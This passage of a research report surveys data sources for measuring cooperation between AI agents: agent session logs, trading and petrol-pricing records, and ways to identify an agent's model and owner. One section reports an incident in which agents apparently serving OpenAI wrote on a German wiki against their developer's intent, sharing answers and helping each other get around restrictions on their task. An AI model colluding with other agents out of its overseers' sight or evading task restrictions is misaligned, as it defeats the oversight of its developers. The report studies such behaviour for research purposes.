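*AgentLogs* covers 307,416 tasks and 549,239 sessions, with more than 64 million log entries. It includes the prompts, the agent's intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and the model used in each session. For a single agent, these are nearly all the fields that a study of cooperation needs. Anyone can download the dataset under an open licence.

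It gives no count of exchanges between agents, and most of the activity is a developer giving the agent a task or the agent calling a tool. Tasks with any recorded session average about 1.8 sessions, but this doesn't show how often agents deal with one another, because a second session may be the same agent resuming its work.

The logs probably include some dealings between agents. The Copilot agent can review pull requests as well as open them, and the logs include its use of comments and issue reports. If it reviewed a change proposed by another company's agent, the log would contain one agent's response to another's work. A researcher could search for such cases by checking whether each pull request or comment came from a known agent account. They would then need to find out whom each agent was working for, because two agents on one project often have the same principal.

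The researchers scanned 1,812,362 public projects that more than ten users had starred, and found agent tasks in 35,810 of them, just under 2%. The sample leaves out private company projects, where agents from different businesses might be more likely to interact. Software that connects a manufacturer's ordering system with a supplier's, for example, would usually be in a private project.

### The German wiki

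On September 4, 2026, a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective published a report on agents that had been writing to each other on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The report, as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 472*, described 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to share answers and to help each other get around restrictions on their work.

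Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. Nobody had designed the wiki as an experiment, so the agents were not responding to a scenario written by researchers.

But these agents were working on a web-retrieval task for their own developer, OpenAI, rather than in ordinary deployment. OpenAI had meant them to read the web without writing on it. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, notes that the investigators were unsure whether the task was part of training or evaluation. All the agents served the same company, so their messages are not multi-principal interactions.

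#### What survived

The Nightingale Collective released the revision and event logs of DseWiki and several smaller wikis on the same hosting service. Murtuza counted 14,591 page revisions and 3,103 named agents in the release. The collective's report gives an estimated 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, so the release seems to lack thousands of posts and about 600 names. Researchers should calculate percentages from the released revisions rather than the estimated 18,000 posts.

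Many of the pages were gone from the wiki before the researchers arrived. Its volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2, deleted pages by hand for weeks and restored the front page at least nine times. The logs list 5,217 deletions. Murtuza could match 3,969 of them to pages whose revisions are in the release, but researchers can't connect the other 1,248, nearly a quarter, to any text. The moderator was trying to clean up the website, so the missing pages are unlikely to be a random sample.

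The public version is also reduced. It omits the raw log files that its entries refer to, and some kinds of event have no page or user attached. The field for network addresses contains only five different values, too few to show which accounts shared a machine. Outsiders can read what the agents wrote but cannot fully check how the collective turned the raw logs into the published files.

#### Which edits were messages

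A wiki stores a message to another agent in the same form as any other edit, so Murtuza had to identify messages by their wording. A first search for general terms such as "message" and "reply" found only 33. After reading samples, Murtuza added words the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and the total rose to 4,320, or 31.6% of the 13,692 revisions analyzed.

Murtuza then checked 132 of the revisions that the second search had flagged and found at least one of the more reliable terms in each. This confirms that the search worked as designed, but the check did not count messages that used other words, so the true share could be higher.

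Adjacent edits on a page are weaker evidence of an exchange. Murtuza found that edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict, largely because agents built up long pages of links over several edits. Counting every pair of names on a page as a conversation would overstate how much the agents communicated. Eight busy general pages, including the front page, would raise the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

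#### What OpenAI confirmed

Before the report came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to findings it had not seen. It confirmed the incident after Reuters published its story. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and promised a framework for reporting such cases. OpenAI did not explain in its statement what it had known or when. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date.

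This confirmation is valuable to researchers because anyone can choose a name that suggests a link with OpenAI, and about half the accounts had such names. But OpenAI's logs would contain much more than the wiki does, including the agents' instructions. They could show how many agents had the same task but never wrote on the wiki.

Without that last number, nobody can work out how often agents behaved this way. *More than Independent* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating the situation, with copies of a model that play a quiz and share a small wiki based on the real one. The experimenters know every opportunity to collude, so they can count how often the copies took one. A measurement made with two copies predicted the rate in groups of up to 16. To test that prediction against the real incident, researchers would need OpenAI's records of the agents that did nothing wrong.

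#### The search for more sites

Other people soon used the released posts to look for similar ones. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases in those posts. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

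Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Searching for known names and phrases also tends to turn up agents that resemble the ones already found. Agents from another developer or with a different writing style could be just as common and go unnoticed.

### Choosing between the sources

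| Source | Completeness | Selection | Models | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts nearly complete in quiet periods; many comments missing | Agents whose owners chose to join | Stated by 1.5% of agents, unverified | No reward for taking part; some cryptocurrency payments |
| AI Village | Nearly complete, without exact prompts | 31 agents in one organisation's experiment | Known | Real websites and accounts, but goals set by the organiser |
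| *AgentLogs* | Detailed logs of more than half a million sessions | Public projects with more than ten stars | Recorded for each session | Working software |
| German wiki | Some posts and all raw logs missing | Agents that found and wrote on the site | Developer confirmed; account names self-chosen | Success on an assigned task |

Moltbook is the only one of the four where agents with different owners routinely meet, but researchers know the least about its models, which makes it a poor place to test a cooperation score. Researchers could improve on this by recruiting owners willing to disclose their agent's model and instructions, then matching those to the agent's public posts. The volunteers would not be typical of all owners, and little of value would still be at stake in the posts.

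For now, the AI Village offers a more practical test. Researchers could run cooperation tests on the model versions used there, then check whether the agents that scored higher more often kept their promises to the group. They should compare only agents working on the same goal at the same time, since some goals make promises easier to keep. With 31 agents in total, each comparison would involve only a few, so the test could detect a large difference between models but would probably miss a small one.

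## Trading and pricing data as an older source

Computer programs have traded against each other in financial markets for decades, leaving large, well-kept records. These programs trade with real money and exchange prices and quantities rather than sentences, whereas agents on Moltbook write a great deal with almost nothing at stake. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that trading in most major kinds of asset is now almost entirely electronic.

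An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell. Order-book messages are the instructions that traders' programs send to the exchange, and the replies it sends back. An instruction might be to buy 500 shares at up to £10 or to cancel an earlier order. An audit trail links the steps of an order, from the customer through the broker to the trade, so that a regulator can trace who did what. Posted-price data record the prices that sellers advertise and when each price changed.

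Most of the programs behind trading and pricing records follow fixed rules or statistical models, so they are not AI agents as this report uses the term. But they act for different principals with conflicting interests, and researchers have worked out how to study them.

### Failed orders on the London Stock Exchange

Suppose a program has offered shares at £10.00 when news from Chicago makes them worth £10.01. Two rival programs rush to buy at the old price while the seller tries to cancel its offer. One buyer's order arrives first. Ordinary order-book data show a single trade. The exchange's messages also include the other buyer's failed order and the seller's failed cancellation, which are the only evidence that three programs were competing.

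Aquilina and colleagues set out to measure how common such races are and how much they cost other investors. Two of the three worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to request the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The third, Budish, is an economist at the University of Chicago. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Each message from a trader includes a code for the user who sent it. The exchange recorded when each message arrived to within a millionth of a second.

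The researchers counted a race when at least two users acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel. All this had to happen within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. They found that:

- the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute
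- the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds
- races made up about 22% of the trading volume in those shares
- six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses
- the average race was worth only about £2, but all the races together were worth about £60 million a year in the UK

These results depend on what counts as acting at the same time. For the full sample of 350 companies, races made up 9.8% of trading volume with a 50-microsecond window and 43.7% with a three-millisecond window. The longer window includes slower firms that may have been competing, but it may also include programs that were reacting to different things.

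The project took about three years from the arrival of the data to the first complete draft, mainly because nobody had used exchange messages for research before. Aquilina and colleagues promised to publish their code, so later teams can work faster, but they still have to obtain the messages. As far as the three researchers knew, most regulators did not collect the messages, and exchanges kept them inconsistently.

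Operators of agent marketplaces could learn from this when they decide what to log. If a seller's agent tries to withdraw an offer just before a buyer's agent accepts it, a log of only offers and acceptances will make the seller look willing. Researchers studying cooperation might then count the seller's later complaint as a broken promise. The log needs to include the failed withdrawal.

### Petrol prices in Germany

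*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used public data, so the researchers did not need a regulator's legal powers. Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which passes the prices on to websites, apps and car navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The researchers had prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

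The data do not show which stations used pricing software, so the researchers had to infer from each station's prices whether and when it had adopted AI-driven software. Trade publications suggested that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its makers said it learned from past prices and sales, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for sudden lasting changes in four kinds of behaviour:

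1. how many times a day the station changed its price
2. how quickly it responded when a competitor changed its price
3. how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
4. how strongly it responded to local weather

For each kind of behaviour, a statistical test compared the periods before and after every possible week and picked the week with the sharpest break. If a station changed its price four times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards, the test would pick the week of the change. One break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

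The next problem was that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If ambitious managers are more likely both to buy it and to raise prices, a simple comparison would not separate the manager's effect from the software's. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's head office to support the software. That decision should not depend on conditions at any one station. But if a head office introduced the software and a new pricing policy together, this method would overstate the software's effect.

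By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%. The increase was much larger where a station had local competitors than where it had none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. After adoption, a station in such a market was no more likely to follow a competitor's price rise, but it was more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, which leaves the competitor little to gain from undercutting it.

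An early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), provides a rough check on how much these results depend on how the team identified adopters. The draft identified them from three kinds of behaviour instead of four, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. It estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, and by about 38% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. The number of adopters and the average effect changed considerably between versions, but the result for markets with full adoption hardly changed, so it is the safest one to rely on.

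The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. The researchers suggest that the software needed this time to learn that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. A week-long study of AI agents, such as Project Deal, would have been too short to show such an effect.

Researchers cannot tell from public prices which company's software a station used. If two neighbouring stations used the same product, it might have coordinated their prices using data from both, whereas two different products would have had to learn from each other's prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software. They say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

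### What regulators can see

European regulators can get information that the public never sees about the programs behind trading orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of June 24, 2016 requires trading venues to record which member firm submitted each order and for which client. Venues must also identify "the person or computer algorithm" responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. When two programs trade with each other, regulators can use these records to identify the program on each side.

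Venues keep the records for five years and hand them over when an authority asks. Each order, including a rejected one, has its own identification code, so an investigator can follow it from arrival to removal. The regulation's articles do not mention cancellation requests that arrive too late. Without those requests, the London study could not have identified all the losers of a race.

The label "algorithmic" covers far more than AI. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. This applies even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Software that only chooses the venue or only tells a trader about an opportunity does not count. ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception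 now, so the label barely narrows a search for AI agents.

A search for orders flagged as algorithmic would find some that no language model influenced and miss some that one did. For example, a simple program might split a fund's large purchase of a share into a hundred small orders. In guidance on such cases, ESMA has said that firms should flag these orders as algorithmic. An order for the same share that a language model decided to place would get the same flag. But if a language model recommended the purchase to a trader, who then typed in the order by hand, the order would get no flag.

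ESMA notes that the EU's main rules on algorithmic trading do not specifically address AI. Its non-binding briefing recommends that firms and national authorities recognise the use of AI in trading. Firms must already review their trading algorithms every year and write a validation report. A national authority could take an algorithm's identification code from the order records, ask the firm which program it refers to, and check in the firm's documents whether that program uses a language model. Academics could not do this because they lack the order records and the power to demand answers from firms.

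Crypto trading platforms in the EU have similar duties. Rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) require them to record the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision and for its execution, because people can use algorithmic trading to manipulate markets, according to a related regulation in the same journal. If a program instead trades directly through a contract on a public blockchain, the ledger contains an address but no field for the algorithm.

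In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks trades across the stock and options markets (Doherty, 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*). It exists so that regulators can monitor the market, and academics cannot simply apply to use it. It would also be of limited help in finding AI agents on newer markets, because it does not cover prediction markets or most crypto trading.

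In November 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it jointly. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it, and exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Newsroom America reports that the SEC would also rescind Rule 613, the basis for the present arrangement. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. If the proposal is adopted, researchers seeking access would deal with one public body instead of 29 organisations, but the change of owner alone would not give them any right to the data.

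### What lawsuits over pricing software have revealed

Prices and order records don't contain the instructions that principals gave their software. Lawsuits sometimes make these instructions public. Clark and Ershov report that in 2022 and 2023 tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. In a similar case filed in January 2023, plaintiffs accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of using a program called Rainmaker to keep room prices high.

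Both sets of lawsuits describe what economists call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The competitors do not need to talk to each other because each deals with the same software company, which can use data from all of them to recommend prices. Logs of competing agents' negotiations could raise a similar problem under competition law if researchers shared them with the wrong people.

The US Justice Department's August 2024 complaint against RealPage is an especially useful public document. It describes the private lease data that landlords supplied, how the software used the data to recommend rents, and how landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically. It also quotes internal messages about what the company and its customers wanted the software to do. These messages are evidence about the instructions layer, which rent data cannot provide.

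A complaint contains one side's allegations, and that side chooses the quotations that help its case. The parties to a lawsuit may exchange many more documents, but courts often let companies keep business secrets in them confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes more of them public. The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. In the Las Vegas case, a judge dismissed the claims based on the complaint, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025, so the public learned more about the legal arguments than about the software.

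Lawsuits also cover an unrepresentative set of markets, since people sue where they suspect harm. Researchers can use court documents to learn how a program worked and what its users expected, but not to estimate how often such programs raise prices. They could learn more by combining court documents with public price data. If a court document revealed when particular landlords began using the software, researchers could compare those dates with public rents and check whether a method like the one for petrol stations would have detected the change.

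### What carries over to AI agents

The two studies lack different things that a comparison with cooperation tests requires.

| What a study needs | London messages | German petrol prices |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each side | Codes for users and firms | Station and brand |
| Software behind each side | Not recorded | Inferred from behaviour |
| Principals' instructions | No | No |
| Options open at the time | Offers in the order book | Competitors' posted prices |
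| Refused or failed offers | Failed orders and cancellations | No record of drivers who went elsewhere |
| Outcome | Price and quantity traded | Posted price, but not litres sold |
| Whether each side kept the agreement | Not in the messages | No agreement on record |

These sources are useful mainly because they record large numbers of interactions with real consequences. They also provide a better record than most agent logs of what else a program could have done. For example, Aquilina and colleagues could use the London messages to reconstruct the offers available at any moment.

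The methods may be even more useful than the data. Procurement logs often don't show when a supplier's staff handed their side of the conversation to an agent. Researchers could look for sudden changes in how fast the supplier replies, how often it replies at night and how much its wording varies, and count a switch only where several of these change at once. They should first test the method on suppliers whose switching dates they know. But a sales manager who starts using an AI assistant to draft replies might cause some of the same changes while still making every decision.

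With the switching dates, researchers could repeat the comparison behind the strongest German result, this time between dealings in which neither side, only one side, or both sides used an agent. If outcomes changed only when both sides used agents, the cause would more likely be how the agents dealt with each other than one agent's skill.

There are good reasons not to apply the findings themselves to AI agents. Trading programs mostly do not converse. An order states a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so it cannot contain an explanation, an apology or a promise to deliver by a certain date. The closest thing to a false statement is an order the trader never intends to complete, and the order alone does not reveal that intention. A race to trade at an outdated price is also a poor test of cooperation, because one program's gain is another's loss and the two have nothing to agree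 on.

The pricing data is also hard to interpret because researchers can't see the instructions the software was given. Suppose two stations keep their prices high and match each other's cuts within minutes. Their owners might have told the software to match every cut, or the software might have learned to do so by trial and error. The prices could be identical in both cases, but a researcher could learn how the software behaves without such instructions only from the second.

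High prices are weak evidence of an agreement between sellers. Clark and Ershov describe experiments in which learning algorithms came to charge high prices without communicating, by punishing rivals that undercut them. They point out that competition authorities have mostly looked for explicit communication, and that a firm that adopts such software on its own would not break the competition laws of most countries. In a Cournot test, a high price counts as cooperation between the firms. If a model with a high Cournot score also charged high prices in a real market, the score would have predicted its pricing, but not whether it keeps its word or treats customers fairly.

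AI agents could supply evidence that the older markets lack. If two pricing agents discussed their prices in words, their transcripts could show whether they had reached an agreement, which investigators of the German stations could not learn from prices. Transcripts without such messages would be less conclusive, since the agents could still have learned to follow each other's prices.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run pricing algorithms through simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flag any that punish a rival for cutting its price. Such a test closely resembles a cooperation test, so it would help to check laboratory tests against real use. If an authority ran the test on software that then set prices in a market like German petrol, where every price change is public, researchers could compare each program's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use. They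 would not need the software's private logs, but the authority would have to publish the test results and name the stations that used each program.

### Language-model agents in today's markets

Language-model agents cannot take part directly in races like those in London, because a model needs far longer than ten microseconds to write even a short answer. They can still choose investments or write the fast programs that carry out the trades. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* that professional traders at large financial institutions expect agents to take over slowly. The traders point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have an interest in believing this, but products for ordinary investors also give agents limited freedom.

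In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents on Kalshi, a large prediction market where people trade contracts on events such as interest-rate decisions. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a customer describes a strategy in ordinary language and the AI turns it into rules, such as buying an investment when the odds of an event change. The customer reviews and approves the rules, which then run as fixed code, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

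The program that sends the order is therefore a script that an AI agent helped write. If two such scripts traded with each other, their records would show how two customers' approved plans interacted, not how two models chose to treat each other.

The records could still be valuable because they connect an instruction to an action. Public presumably holds the customer's request and the approved rules, while Kalshi handles the trades. A researcher with both sets of records could see what the customer asked for, how the AI interpreted it and what happened, which is more than the London messages show. The researcher would usually not know whether the other side of a trade was a person, a conventional trading program or another customer's script.

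On crypto markets, language models have made trading decisions themselves. In late 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded with $10,000 on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange with public records. The organisers said which account each model used, so anyone could connect a trade to a model. But the contest was a live test, like the seven AI-run businesses, rather than ordinary deployment, and the models' counterparties were mostly unidentified.

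Some agents on the Olas marketplace buy a forecast from another agent and then bet on the event in a blockchain prediction market. A researcher can compare the forecast with the bet to see whether the agent followed it. On Omen, one of the markets these agents have used, they trade with a fixed formula that adjusts the price after each bet, so only the forecast purchase is a transaction between two agents.

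There is less public evidence of language models setting prices for goods. The German data end in 2018, before such agents existed, and the RealPage and Las Vegas lawsuits concern older kinds of pricing software. Clark and Ershov mention one seller of AI-based pricing software with more than 300 customer deployments in manufacturing, chemicals and other industries, but this does not show that a language model chose any of the prices. A behavioural test like the German one would not show it either, since an older learning program could also change prices often and respond quickly to competitors.

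In ordinary market data, an order chosen by a language model looks like any other, because the data shows the price, quantity and side but not how the sender decided. Without an agent identifier that names the model, an outsider can recognise such orders only where someone has disclosed the account. Brokers can identify them more easily, since a company like Public knows which of its customers' strategies began as a conversation with an AI. Anyone counting AI-driven trades would therefore have to start with the brokers and then trace their orders to the exchange.

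## Identifying the agent, the model and the owner behind a record

Most people who hold a record of a deal know less than a broker does about who is behind it, and often have only an account name or a network address to go on. When they ask who acted, they are asking five separate questions:

1. Was it an AI agent, a script or a person?
2. Which model did the agent run on, and which version?
3. What instructions and tools did it have?
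4. Which principal did it act for?
5. Was it the same agent as last time?

Suppose the dealer in the mixer example sells through one marketplace account for a year. In March its application maker switches to a newer model. In June the owner tells the agent to stop giving discounts, and in September an employee answers messages by hand for two weeks. Buyers see the same account name throughout. They can use it to identify the principal, unless the dealer has sold the account, but not to tell when any of these changes happened.

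To compare records with the results of cooperation tests, researchers most need to know the model version, because each test score applies to only one version. Next most important are the agent's instructions, since an order never to give discounts can make a cooperative model look stubborn. Researchers also need to know who owns each agent, so that they can exclude dealings between agents with the same owner, and they need to recognise returning agents to study reputation.

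### Early proposals and what followed

Alan Chan and co-authors proposed much of this before there were many agents to identify. In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggested attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases. An identifier could point to a particular agent or show only that an agent was involved, and it could link to an "agent card" with more information. That June, *IDs for AI Systems* proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which lets people apply what they know about other 747s. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that IDs could help people respond to incidents and act against the particular agents causing harm.

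Developers have since built several ways to identify agents, but most don't identify a specific instance of an agent. Signed web requests identify the service that sent them, blockchain registries identify an entry that somebody owns, and purchase mandates identify a transaction that somebody approved.

The prototype described in *AICID* (2026) comes closer to what researchers need. It would give AI systems that do scientific work a public record of their name and type, base model and version, human operator and published work. For agents that trade, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also cover the agent's control of a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Such a record would help with all five questions if someone checked it and kept it up to date.

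### Self-description and network addresses

A program that requests a web page usually sends a User-Agent string, a short text that names the software. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, sends "ChatGPT-User". Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can send the same text. An agent may also send the Chrome browser's string just so that pages display properly.

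A website can check an agent's claimed identity by comparing the request's network address with the addresses that the agent's maker publishes. The address is harder to fake than the claimed identity, because the website sends its reply to that address. But cloud companies rent out their addresses to many customers, and Meunier and Major warn that little may connect a published range of addresses to the company using it.

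*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only 7 of 30 agents published both stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges. Another 6 used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

Agents that identify themselves can lose access to websites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing only the User-Agent string. Requests labelled ChatGPT-User got the same page as an ordinary browser on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Sites refused 0.5% of requests with a Firefox string and 5.7% of those labelled as an unknown bot. The researchers also had a genuine Claude fetcher, working from Anthropic's published addresses, request pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. Much of the loss of access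 therefore falls on agents that can't prove the name they give.

Some merchant sites also refuse agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchant sites with two kinds of openly automated visitor. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites.

Researchers who count declared agents in a shop's log will miss the agents that the shop turned away and those that posed as web browsers to avoid being refused. If developers of more cautious models are more likely to declare their agents, the deals in the log will overrepresent less cautious models.

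### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major's draft standard describes, replaces a claimed name with a cryptographic signature. An agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that web address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key listed at that address signed part of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who stole the private key could sign as the operator, and someone who intercepted a request could reuse its signature on the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

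The signature may not cover the message. If the bakery's agent sent an offer of $1,350 in the body of a signed request, the signature would prove nothing about the amount unless the agent had also signed a digest, a short value computed from the body. Researchers who receive signed logs should check which parts the signature covers before treating it as proof of what an agent offered.

Signatures are better evidence of continuity. The operator can replace its keys without changing its web address, so a website can recognise the service months later. But thousands of customers may use one service, and the signature does not distinguish between their agents or show which model each one used. An operator can also abandon its address and start again under another.

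Request signing is growing from a small base. The 2025 index found only one agent, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore now signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures, but the system is still niche on the open web. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots' requests, and Google began signing in June. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that Google signs only some of its bot traffic.

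### Public registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain. Its identity registry has run on Ethereum since January 29, 2026. Each entry is a token that points to a file describing the agent and the services it offers. Anyone can create an entry, and the file contains whatever the entry's owner chooses to declare.

Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 entries on three blockchains by May 13. A valid file and at least one working service were present for 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half of that chain's total, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes how one person can inflate such counts by using many wallets to register what is really one agent, or by using one wallet to register many.

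A registry entry proves which wallet owns it, but it is weak evidence that a returning agent is the same one, because the owner can sell the token or point it to a different file. The registry clears the agent's payment wallet when the token changes owners, so researchers can find sales in the public record. A change of the model behind the same service may leave no trace.

An agent's reputation in the registry is also cheap to fake or destroy. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost at about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The coordinated reviewing they found on Base occurs on all three blockchains, and they flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on each.

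### Card-network schemes and purchase mandates

When an agent buys something for a person, a signed record of what that person approved may be the most useful evidence about them. Google's payment standard AP2 uses two such records, an Intent Mandate for what the user wants the agent to do and a Cart Mandate for the purchase. The merchant must also sign the checkout it offers. Card networks have introduced schemes that identify the agent and record what the shopper authorised.

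These records are hard to forge without stealing a key or taking over an account. But de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that the records cover the transaction, not the decision behind it, so a signed cart may differ from what the person asked for. The records also exist only where merchants have adopted the system.

For research on bargaining, an Intent Mandate could supply part of the instructions layer. If the bakery's owner had signed a mandate for a dough mixer at no more than $1,500, delivered by the 20th, a researcher would know the bakery's ceiling without seeing the rest of its agent's instructions. The researcher still wouldn't know the dealer's floor, because the merchant signs its offer, not the lowest price it would accept.

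### Evidence from behaviour

A script can use a signed identity as easily as an AI agent can, so *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) looks for evidence that a language model took part. In its challenges, a program turns a set of invented facts into a long report and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The method assumes that simple scripts can't answer correctly. But a script could send the challenge to a model and then continue its fixed routine, so passing proves only that a model answered the question.

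Moltbook's own checks have let people through and blocked an agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past its agent verification to run large spam campaigns. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that Moltbook suspended for failing an AI-verification challenge and later reinstated. The account had posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous one.

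Websites can also watch how visitors behave. Xu and Li recorded 720 shopping visits by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Their classifiers distinguished the three groups with an average accuracy of 95.8%. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agent frameworks, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy from their connections, timing and mouse movements. Both results come from small, controlled tests. Agents in real use run on many more combinations of software, and some operators try to make their agents look human.

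Identifying the model is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and timing. They used a classifier to identify the model from this behavior. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of a model's visits it found, ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model and task.

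All 14 models used the same harness, the software that lets a model control a browser. When the classifier was trained on one harness and tested on another, its results fell almost to chance. Training on both raised F1 to between 74% and 81%. The classifier was also poor at recognising that a visitor ran on a model it had never seen. Like the petrol-station method, it would first need to be tested on known cases.

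Writing style can help researchers recognise a returning agent. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier matched texts to their authors with 89.6% accuracy on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit. The agents may have been easier to recognise because their instructions were fixed. If so, an owner could make an existing agent look like a new one by rewriting its instructions, and two agents with the same instructions might look like one.

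The table shows what each kind of evidence contributes to the five questions.

| Evidence | Agent, script or person | Model and version | Instructions and tools | Principal | Same agent as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Claim only | Claim, if given | Claim, if given | Claim, if given | Same name |
| Network address | No | No | No | Service at most | Weak evidence |
| Signed web request | No | No | No | Service only | Same service |
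| ERC-8004 entry | No | Claim, if given | Claimed services | Wallet that owns the entry | Same entry, perhaps a new owner |
| Card scheme or mandate | Agent named by the scheme | No | What the shopper approved | Shopper | Depends on the scheme |
| Challenge | A model answered | No | No | No | No |
| Timing and style | Estimate | Estimate, for known models and software | No | No | Estimate |

Normally, only the agent's operator can supply the exact model version and the full instructions. Even then, researchers have to trust that the operator has not changed the logs.

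### How much of Moltbook did people direct?

Some studies of Moltbook assume that its users are AI agents, as the site says. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, treat all the posts in their data as the work of autonomous agents and conclude that agents regulate each other by warning against risky instructions. If people or scripts wrote many of those warnings, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether every account was non-human, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents or imitate an agent.

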